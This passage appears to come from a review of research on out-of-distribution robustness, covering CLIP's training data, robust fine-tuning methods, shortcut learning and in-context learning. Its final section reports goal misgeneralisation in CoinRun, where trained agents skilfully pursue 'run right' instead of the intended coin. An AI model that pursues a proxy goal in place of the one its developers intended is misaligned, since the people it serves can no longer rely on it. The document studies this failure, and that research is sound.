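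Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, on most rendition tests, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. They expect this to hold at larger scales, which seems reasonable given how stable the ratio was, but nobody has tested it at CLIP's original 400 million images.

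The study has a weakness in that it did not control which objects appeared in each training set. If LAION-Natural had few photographs of the objects in the tests, the model would do badly on drawings of them for that reason alone. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the model did well on the photograph tests, which cover many of the same objects. The classifiers also made mistakes. At 98% precision, as many as a million of the images in LAION-Natural may not be clear photographs, so the score with no renditions at all might be lower than 17.8%.

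CLIP learned something about drawings from photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

CLIP also did not need drawings in its training data to be robust to changes within photography. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet models misclassified them, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. This robustness could still come from training data that covers such changes, since 57 million web photographs probably include many unusual angles and backgrounds.

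### When other styles help with a new one

LAION-Natural excludes every drawn style at once. A supporter of broad data could reply that photographs alone are not broad enough, because a model needs to see several styles before it can learn to ignore style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by leaving out one style at a time.

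They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and added images from DomainNet's five other styles in different combinations. Every test used the same 15 kinds of object, including axes, bananas and lions, but the model had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. For each test style, the mixed training sets were similar in size. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. "Doodles" are DomainNet's very simple Quickdraw drawings.

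| Training data | Sketches | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and the other four styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| The same, plus the test style for 330 other classes | 28.1 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus the test style for all classes | 44.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

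The second row is the best evidence here that a model can learn to handle a new style from varied data. For sketches and clip art, adding the other styles closed just over two fifths of the gap between photographs only and full coverage. It did not help with paintings and helped very little with doodles.

The gains also depended on which styles were added. Adding clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while adding infographics and doodles helped little or slightly reduced it. Sketches were the most useful addition for clip art. Training on many styles can therefore be of little use if none of them resembles the new one.

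Kempf and colleagues also found that when the total amount of data was limited, coverage of the test style helped more than a variety of styles. A model trained on photographs and sketches of all the objects scored 50.3% on sketches, compared with 44.3% when the same amount of training data also included the other styles.

The third row is more surprising, because CLIP was slightly less accurate on sketches of the 15 test objects after training on sketches of 330 other classes than after training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If the model has seen sketches of cats but never of lions, it may learn that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen in that style. They tested this by replacing the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, as one would expect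 if the shortcut had been lowering accuracy.

This problem may be smaller in larger, more mixed datasets. When Kempf and colleagues started from a collection of about 10 million web images, which already contained many drawings, partial exposure to sketches no longer reduced accuracy. The model scored 51.7%, compared with 51.2% when they added only the other styles.

Doodles remained the clearest failure. In one experiment, a model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. The researchers compared the model's internal features and found that it processed doodles more separately from the other styles, so learning about lions from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise a doodle of one. Removing words like "doodle" from the captions made the model's final image vectors for doodles more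 similar to those for other styles, but accuracy on classes it had not seen as doodles stayed near zero.

### Recombining things the model has seen

*Compositional generalisation* means recognising a new combination of familiar parts, such as a sketch of a dog after seeing sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP did so well in the 2023 experiment, where the training data still contained sketches of other things and photographs of the test objects. They say that more analysis is needed to rule out other factors. One possible factor is that the deletions missed some less similar sketches of the same objects.

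CLIP handles new combinations of familiar objects well. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested models on matching captions to photographs, using examples whose objects had each appeared in the model's training data but never all together. When searching for the photograph that matched a caption, the models did about as well on these examples as on familiar combinations.

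The models' success depended on how often each object had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues predicted it from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies $f(o_i)$:

$$f_{avg} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

For example, if one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean is only 10,000. The rarer object therefore limits performance even if the other is very common. The method counts only objects, so it does not test whether CLIP combines objects with styles equally well.

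Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied what kind of data makes recombination possible. They trained networks from scratch on simple images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and tested them on unseen pairs. The networks did better when the training data included more colours, shapes and pairs, but not when it only included more images of the same pairs.

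Uselis and colleagues also give a reason why variety can be so efficient. Suppose a network represents each image as a sum, $u_{\text{red square}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}}$. They prove that such a network needs training on only two combinations for each colour and each shape to handle all the rest. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 of the 10,000 possible pairs. In their experiments, this structure emerged only when the training data were highly varied, and pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO seemed to have it only in part.

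These results support the view that the breadth of training data matters more than its size. A model can handle far more situations than its training data contain, but only if it has seen the parts of those situations in enough different combinations to learn that the parts are separate.

### Adding conditions to a driving model's training

Developers of driving models also have to choose which conditions to include in the training data. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) studied this choice in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, using a simulator where they could change the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users separately.

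A model using image features from BLIP-2, a broadly pretrained vision-language model, was trained to drive on rural roads on dry summer days. It scored 100% in those conditions but 60.6% in a city on the same kind of day. Adding rural driving at night to the training data raised the city score to 70.1%. The model had still not trained on any city driving, so the gain did not come simply from training data that covered the test conditions.

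But this was the largest gain from adding night driving, and it was not typical. Both models were scored on twelve conditions that neither had seen in training. Adding night driving raised accuracy in five of them and lowered it in seven, and the average fell by 0.3 points. On rural roads at night with animals, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.8%, even though the training data included night driving. Each score comes from 100 simulated drives, so some of these changes may be noise. The experiment shows that adding a second environment can help with an unseen one, but gives little reason to expect it to help on average.

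Mallak and Maalouf also conclude that targeted exposure to difficult conditions can partly substitute for more data. Models without pretrained features averaged an OOD score of 51.5% when trained on one recorded drive from rural autumn, compared with 45.4% when trained on five drives from rural spring. The choice of data mattered more than the number of drives here, although a dry autumn day is not obviously a difficult condition.

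They overestimate how much scale adds. They report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of drives from 5 to 14, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger from summer. With summer drives in both sets, the score rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points.

Broad pretraining made a much larger difference. With the same 14 drives, features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2 raised the average OOD score from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. Much of this gain probably comes from coverage, since web images include many cities, night scenes and snowy roads. However, the driving model had learned to steer only on rural summer days, and it could still use those features to drive in other conditions.

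### Is the robustness an illusion?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a fair description of CLIP's scores on sketches and paintings if one takes them as evidence that CLIP can recognise styles it has never seen. CLIP was trained on millions of drawings, so sketches are not OOD for it as they are for a model trained on ImageNet.

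"Illusion" is too strong as a general verdict on broad data. The model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, far above chance with hundreds of possible classes, and Kempf and colleagues found real gains on sketches and clip art from training on other styles. The project page for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* makes the milder claim that such images in the training set "significantly influenced" CLIP's performance.

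The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs a model that recognises drawings, because they can add drawings to the training data with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. It matters when a developer cannot list in advance the conditions the model will face, or cannot get enough examples of them. A high score on sketches is then weak evidence that the model will work on, say, images from a new kind of medical scanner.

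Coverage can also take a lot of data. Udandarao (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises linearly as the number of training examples grows exponentially. If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds five points, the next five points take another 90,000 examples. Combinations of concepts are even harder to cover. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of common nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur in LAION-400M. No realistic dataset will contain every combination, so a model has to be able to recombine what it has seen.

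Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained all their CLIP models in the usual way, so they did not test whether a specialised method could learn more about drawings from the same photographs. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that method matters more where coverage is poor. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Their specialised method did about as well as existing ones on the datasets most like ImageNet, but significantly better on those least like it.

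They also tried to simulate unseen domains by making CLIP "forget" DomainNet, which takes much less computation than retraining it without those images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. But accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure damaged more than the model's knowledge of particular styles. This makes it a less reliable test than training without those styles from the start.

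## Fine-tuning a broadly pretrained model: where the method matters

Most of the evidence for CLIP's robustness comes from zero-shot tests. Developers who have labelled examples of their own task usually fine-tune the model on them to make it more accurate on that task, but this can also make it less robust. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it under five natural shifts.

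| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Old and new weights averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all the layers raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points and on its close copy, ImageNetV2, by 6.3. It lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on renditions and by 12.3 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier ImageNet model misclassified.

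A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less robust. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with two different learning rates, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain the loss in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Developers usually give a pretrained network a new last layer with random weights and then train all the layers together. While the last layer is still poor, the earlier layers change to compensate, but only in ways that affect the training examples.

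A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each input has two coordinates and the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has produced the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which is correct except for its scale. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number $v$ that starts at zero. In every fine-tuning example, $x_2 = 0$.

If we train only $v$, it reaches 2, and the model is right everywhere. If we train everything, $v$ and $b_1$ both grow, but $b_2$ stays at 1 because no training example depends on it. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −1 and stops when $v b_1 = 2$, which gives $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The model then computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is still perfect on the training distribution but wrong on any input where $x_2$ is not zero.

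Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. They propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, $v$ would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and the feature would not be distorted.

They compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% in distribution and 59.3% OOD, while training only the last layer averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning scored highest on both, at 85.7% and 68.9%. Even when the researchers used the OOD test data to choose when to stop full fine-tuning, it averaged 61.3% OOD, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

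The average gap depends heavily on three of the ten tests. Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning by 24.2 points on DomainNet, where the models had learned from sketches, and by about 18 points each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Full fine-tuning did better on the two tests that closely copy the training distribution. It also did better when the pretrained features were worse, scoring 71% OOD against 66% for the last layer alone with an older pretrained network on a dataset of animals. Preserving pretrained features is therefore useful when they are good and the shift is large.

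### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, works after fine-tuning has finished. If $\theta_0$ is the list of weights in the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ the list after fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. The result is the last row of the table above, which beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on average under the shifts.

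Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the weights of the zero-shot model and those of the fine-tuned model. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network no better than guessing. Here, fine-tuning started from the zero-shot model's weights, but they do not have a full explanation. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, averaging the weights was the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model was more confident under distribution shift and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more accurate.

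Averaging needs no extra data. In most of the experiments, $\alpha = 0.5$ was close to the best value, so the method did not need tuning on the test domain, unlike invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST. Compared with fine-tuning alone, averaging also raised performance by 3.5 points on satellite images from WILDS and by 6.2 points on its wildlife photographs, even though the zero-shot model scored below 30% on both.

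*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied the technique to language models, averaging versions from early and late in fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The aim was to combine the early version's more varied answers with the late version's higher accuracy on a single attempt. This is a related benefit, not a test of robustness to new kinds of problem.

### DomainBed's methods on a CLIP model

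These findings suggest that DomainBed's results might have been different with a better pretrained model. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They used five of DomainBed's datasets, again holding out one domain at a time, and started every method from the same CLIP-type model, pretrained on LAION-400M.

The table also divides the test images by how well the model had learned them during pretraining, as explained below. The target-trained model is a reference point, trained on 80% of the images in every domain, including the test domain.

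| Average accuracy (%) | All images | Well learned | Poorly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning (ERM) | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Last layer first | 66.3 | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Target-trained | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

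In the original DomainBed comparison, no algorithm beat ERM by a full point, but here CLIPood beat it by 12.6. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered the score of the starting model, zero-shot CLIP, by 6.0 points, so almost half of CLIPood's lead comes from avoiding that loss. The other 6.6 points are an improvement over zero-shot CLIP.

The kind of method mattered a great deal. CORAL, which matches features across the training domains, did slightly worse than ERM. Most of the methods that did well keep the model close to its pretrained state. MIRO trains the model so that its internal features stay informative about CLIP's original ones. CLIPood averages the old and new weights and uses CLIP's text network in its loss. MPA averages the weights from successive steps of fine-tuning. Training the last layer first gained only 0.8 points over ERM, far less than in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

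ERM might have done better with more tuning, because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's designers recommended instead of DomainBed's random search. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites another paper by Teterwak and others in which a better-tuned ERM outperformed all the recent specialised methods it was compared with on DomainBed. The 12.6-point advantage over ERM is therefore probably not fixed.

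### What the methods add to pretraining

Mayilvahanan and colleagues had shown that web-scale pretraining data contain many images in the styles used for testing. Teterwak and colleagues wanted to know whether the methods worked only on images that CLIP already understood. For each test image $I$, they measured how closely CLIP's image vector matched its vector for the correct label $T$, such as "a photo of a dog", before any fine-tuning:

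$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its closest match in LAION did. A similar image in the pretraining data is evidently not enough if the model did not learn to connect that image with the right word.

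The researchers called images with scores of at least 0.21 well learned and those with lower scores poorly learned. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and those above 0.40, which often contained the object's name as text.

They conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones. CLIPood trailed the target-trained model by 6.3 points on well-learned images and by 18.7 points on poorly learned ones. The newest method also did no better on the poorly learned images than a combination of two older methods.

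The same results also support a reading more favourable to CLIPood. On poorly learned images, it beat ERM by 10.1 points and the zero-shot model by 9.0. On well-learned images, it beat the zero-shot model by only 5.7 points, although there was less room for improvement. CLIPood removed 27% of the zero-shot model's errors on well-learned images and 17% on poorly learned ones, so it helped proportionally less where pretraining had failed.

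The split also exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Teterwak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.21 because accuracy began to rise sharply there, so the low accuracy below it partly reflects how they defined the groups. Poorly learned images also seem to be harder in general. They often show the object as a small part of a larger scene, and even the model trained on the target data scored 15.2 points lower on them.

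Most of the remaining gap comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita. Without it, CLIPood averages 66.4% on poorly learned images and the target-trained model averages 74.0%, which narrows the gap from 18.7 points to 7.6. On well-learned images, the gap almost disappears, at 90.0% against 90.4%.

### Wildlife cameras

On Terra Incognita's photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, zero-shot CLIP scored 33.2%, ERM 39.0% and CLIPood 58.5%. The model trained on target data reached 92.4%. On the poorly learned images, the zero-shot model scored 4.5%, and no method exceeded 24.9%.

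Neither broad pretraining nor a better method was enough here. In DomainBed, ERM scored 47.2% on this dataset after pretraining on ImageNet alone. The networks and tuning differed, but there is no sign that pretraining on 400 million web images helped ERM on this dataset. The specialised methods helped considerably but still left a gap of 33.9 points. The target-trained model shows that most of the animals can be identified from the photographs, but its training and test images came from the same fixed cameras, so some of its accuracy may depend on familiar backgrounds.

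Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*. They compared methods on DomainNet, whose styles are common on the web, and on the WILDS wildlife photographs. For the wildlife data, they report macro F1, a score out of 100 that weights every species equally.

| OOD performance | DomainNet (accuracy) | Wildlife cameras (macro F1) |
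|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| PACE | 71.5 | 32.3 |
| CLIPood | 61.6 | 24.7 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered performance on DomainNet and almost tripled it on the wildlife photographs. PACE, which adds noise to the features during fine-tuning and trains the model to give consistent results, did better than plain fine-tuning on DomainNet but worse on the wildlife photographs. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that preserving pretrained features helps only when those features suit the task.

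GMixout, the researchers' own method, is designed to avoid this trade-off. It lets only about a tenth of the weights change at a time and holds the rest at reference values. These start as the pretrained weights but change during training, so the model can move further from the pretrained weights when the task requires it. GMixout did best on both datasets, but it beat plain fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs by only 2.0 points.

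In this study, CLIPood did no better than plain fine-tuning on DomainNet and much worse on the wildlife photographs, although it was the best single method in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison. The two studies use different pretrained models and train on different numbers of domains, so a method's rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another.

### Shortcuts in the fine-tuning data

Even a fine-tuning method that perfectly preserved pretrained features would not prevent every failure. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in those data. Pretraining may let a model fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs work at night too. But if 90% of the cats in those photographs are indoors and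 90% of the dogs are outdoors, pretraining will not stop the model from relying on the setting to tell them apart.

They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. If the fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace $W$, gradient descent from pretrained weights $w_{init}$ ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{W} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{init}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the pretrained weights orthogonal to $W$, and it affects only inputs outside $W$. In the cats and dogs example, the fine-tuning data contain both animals in both settings, so they alone determine how much weight the setting gets.

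In this model, fine-tuning leaves the useful part of pretraining intact. In Kumar and colleagues' example, which has one more layer, fine-tuning changes predictions even on inputs outside the training subspace. The theorem therefore overstates how well fine-tuned models extrapolate. It may also overstate the problem of bias, because deep networks can reach different solutions on the same data.

Experiments with modified ImageNet images supported the argument. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models in three ways. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when they tinted the training images so that colour predicted the label and then broke that link in the test, or when they changed how common each class was. It helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had tints that the training images lacked.

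The argument may also explain why pretraining helps so little on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Across 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on that test was 1.80 points. The largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images.

If pretraining and methods against shortcuts address different failures, a developer might need both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that combining them gave the benefits of each. They also tested targeted data on CelebA, the hair-colour dataset with few blond men. A pretrained model fine-tuned on only 64 carefully balanced examples was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole dataset. Pretraining apparently made variety in the fine-tuning data less important, but someone still had to identify the bias and remove it.

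### Do larger models make the methods unnecessary?

Gains from a specialised method might disappear as pretrained models improve. Zhu and colleagues tested this on PACS. Their method gives the classifier a short description of the image's style, such as "a pencil sketch", along with the image's features. They froze the pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier.

| Accuracy on PACS (%) | ERM | With style description | Gain |
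|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 | 0.2 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 | 0.8 |

Switching to the large model raised ERM's accuracy by 3.6 to 8.5 points, much more than the style description did. But the method's gains in points had to shrink as accuracy approached 100%. With DINOv3, the share of errors that the description removed hardly fell, from 19% for the small model to 17% for the large one. The models compared also differ in size, not in the breadth of their pretraining data.

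A single classifier can work for every style in PACS, because a dog is labelled "dog" in all of them. Zhu and colleagues also tested a task where the right answer depends on the domain. In a dataset of sentences rated from very negative to very positive, people often rated the same sentence differently. ERM predicted a given person's rating with 49.1% accuracy, and CORAL and group DRO did no better. Adding the person's age, region and other details raised accuracy to 90.5%. More sentences would not have solved ERM's problem, because the text alone does not show who is rating it. However, the method that used personal details had information at test time that the others lacked. On product reviews by people who were not in the training data, a similar method, which used other reviews by the same person, gained only 1.2 points.

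Medical scans provide a stronger case for specialised methods. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline organs, blood vessels and tumours in three-dimensional scans. They started with anatomix, a pretrained model whose features change little between types of scanner. Their method, MaskGen, keeps anatomix frozen and gives a second network both the anatomix features and the original scan. During training, MaskGen randomly hides some of these inputs so the second network cannot rely on the scan alone.

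The table shows Dice scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how well the predicted and correct outlines overlap. GIN+IPA is a specialised augmentation method that does not use anatomix.

| Dice score under the shift | ERM | Fine-tuned anatomix | GIN+IPA | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 38.9 | 37.7 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
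| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.3 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Hearts, more severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

MaskGen beat fine-tuning on all six datasets, by as much as 30.5 points on brain vessels. Fine-tuned anatomix did worse than ERM on four of the six, so plain fine-tuning seems to have made poor use of the pretrained features. MaskGen's advantage depends on those features as well as on the masking. In validation tests on brain vessels, adding the features without masking scored 49.0, compared with 52.2 for the best amount of masking.

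GIN+IPA provides the clearest evidence here that a method can help without a pretrained model. It averaged 58.0 over the six datasets, compared with 48.8 for ERM and 59.7 for MaskGen.

Anatomix is also not broadly pretrained in the way CLIP is. Its developers trained it entirely on synthetic scans to make its features stable across scanners. When Diaz and colleagues replaced it in MaskGen with nnInteractive, a model trained on far more real scans, validation scores fell on four of the six datasets.

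## Small transformers and CoinRun: how varied data changes the rule or goal a model learns

The image experiments measured how much broad data helped, but most did not show why. One explanation starts from the fact that several rules can fit the same training data. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a model can learn to recognise cows from either the animal or the grass. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe this as two settings of a network's weights that do equally well in training but behave differently in the test. Which setting training produces depends on the network's *inductive biases*, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and on chance factors such as the initial weights.

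When two rules fit the training data equally well, more varied data can favour one of them. For example, adding cows on sand to the training set causes errors for the grass rule but not for the animal rule. Invariance penalties such as IRM's try to favour the right rule through the training objective instead. Researchers can study the effect of varied data closely in small models, because they control everything in the training data.

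### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on a copying task. A trigger symbol appears twice in each sequence, and the model has to output the symbol that came after it the first time. After "k m # x p q #", for example, the answer is "x".

In every training sequence, the same number $\ell$ of irrelevant symbols comes before each trigger. A model can therefore succeed either by finding the earlier trigger and copying the symbol after it (an *induction head*) or by copying the symbol halfway along the sequence. The test sequences have unequal gaps. In "k # x m p q #", for example, an induction head still gives "x", but copying the middle symbol gives "m".

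Kawata and colleagues proved that the choice between the two rules depends on how varied the gap lengths are. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap length $\ell$, their measure is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A lower $R$ means more varied gap lengths. $R$ is 1 if every gap has length 3, and 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. With $N$ different trigger symbols, the threshold is on the order of $1/N$. The trained model copies by content regardless of gap length when $R$ is well below the threshold, but fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when $R$ is well above it.

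The proof is based on which connections the first steps of training strengthen. At the start, the model spreads its attention evenly over the sequence, so each sequence strengthens connections by an amount roughly proportional to $1/\ell$. The content rule needs a connection from a trigger to the symbol after its earlier copy. This connection is the same for every gap length, so the contributions add up. The position rule needs a connection from the last position to the halfway position, which differs for each gap length. Varied lengths therefore divide the positional signal into many weak parts. Extra trigger symbols weaken the content signal in the same way, which is why the threshold falls as $N$ grows.

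Unlike the shortcut in the cow example, the halfway rule remains 100% accurate on the training data however much the gap length varies, because the two gaps in each training sequence are always equal. The variation only makes the rule harder to learn.

Which gap lengths the training data includes also matters. Suppose there are five triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/5. If gap lengths start at 1 and are equally common, training has to include every length up to 83. If they start at 5, the eight lengths from 5 to 12 are enough.

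In experiments with a one-layer transformer, accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the range of training lengths widened. A three-layer transformer trained in the standard way showed the same pattern, but the transition was less sharp. The proof covers a much simpler case, in which the model has one layer, each of two weight matrices is trained for a single step, and the identity of each preceding symbol is given to the model directly.

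### How wide a range of tasks is enough?

The copying task has two competing rules. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead studied a continuous range of tasks in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* and measured how much of that range a transformer must train on before it can handle the rest.

Each task is a list $w$ of ten numbers, scaled to length one, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The transformer receives a series of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and must predict the output for the latest input. It has to infer the task from these examples without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. All the training tasks came from a cap of the sphere, which contains every point within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction.

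Goddard and colleagues increased $\phi$ in steps of 15°. Up to about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Beyond that, they did about equally well on every task, including those almost directly opposite the centre of the cap. Adding noise to the outputs moved this threshold to about 135°, whereas it stayed near 120° across models with two, three and ten layers. Depth can still improve accuracy. On a related in-context task, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that deeper models and more varied pretraining data both reduced errors.

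A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so these models generalised from most of the tasks to the rest. The threshold was about 120° in both cases, which suggests that generalisation depends on how widely the training tasks differ rather than on what share of all tasks they make up.

The number of tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Models trained on too few tasks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many similar tasks did well on new ones inside the cap but not outside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well everywhere.

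The models' built-in biases must also have contributed. A predictor that used the training distribution optimally would rule out every task outside the cap, because no such task occurs in training. The transformers did better than this predictor on tasks opposite the cap, so they generalised partly because they had not learned the optimal solution for their training data. Goddard and colleagues have no theory that explains the threshold. They also cite studies in which transformers failed under other shifts, such as a change in the inputs $x_i$ or test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

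### CoinRun: skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A model that learns the wrong rule for copying just gives wrong answers, but an agent that learns the wrong goal may pursue it skilfully. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run right" therefore earned the same reward on all 100,000 training levels.

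When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

Others have replicated the result. Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed how much reward the agent collected. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels where it was placed at random. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters.

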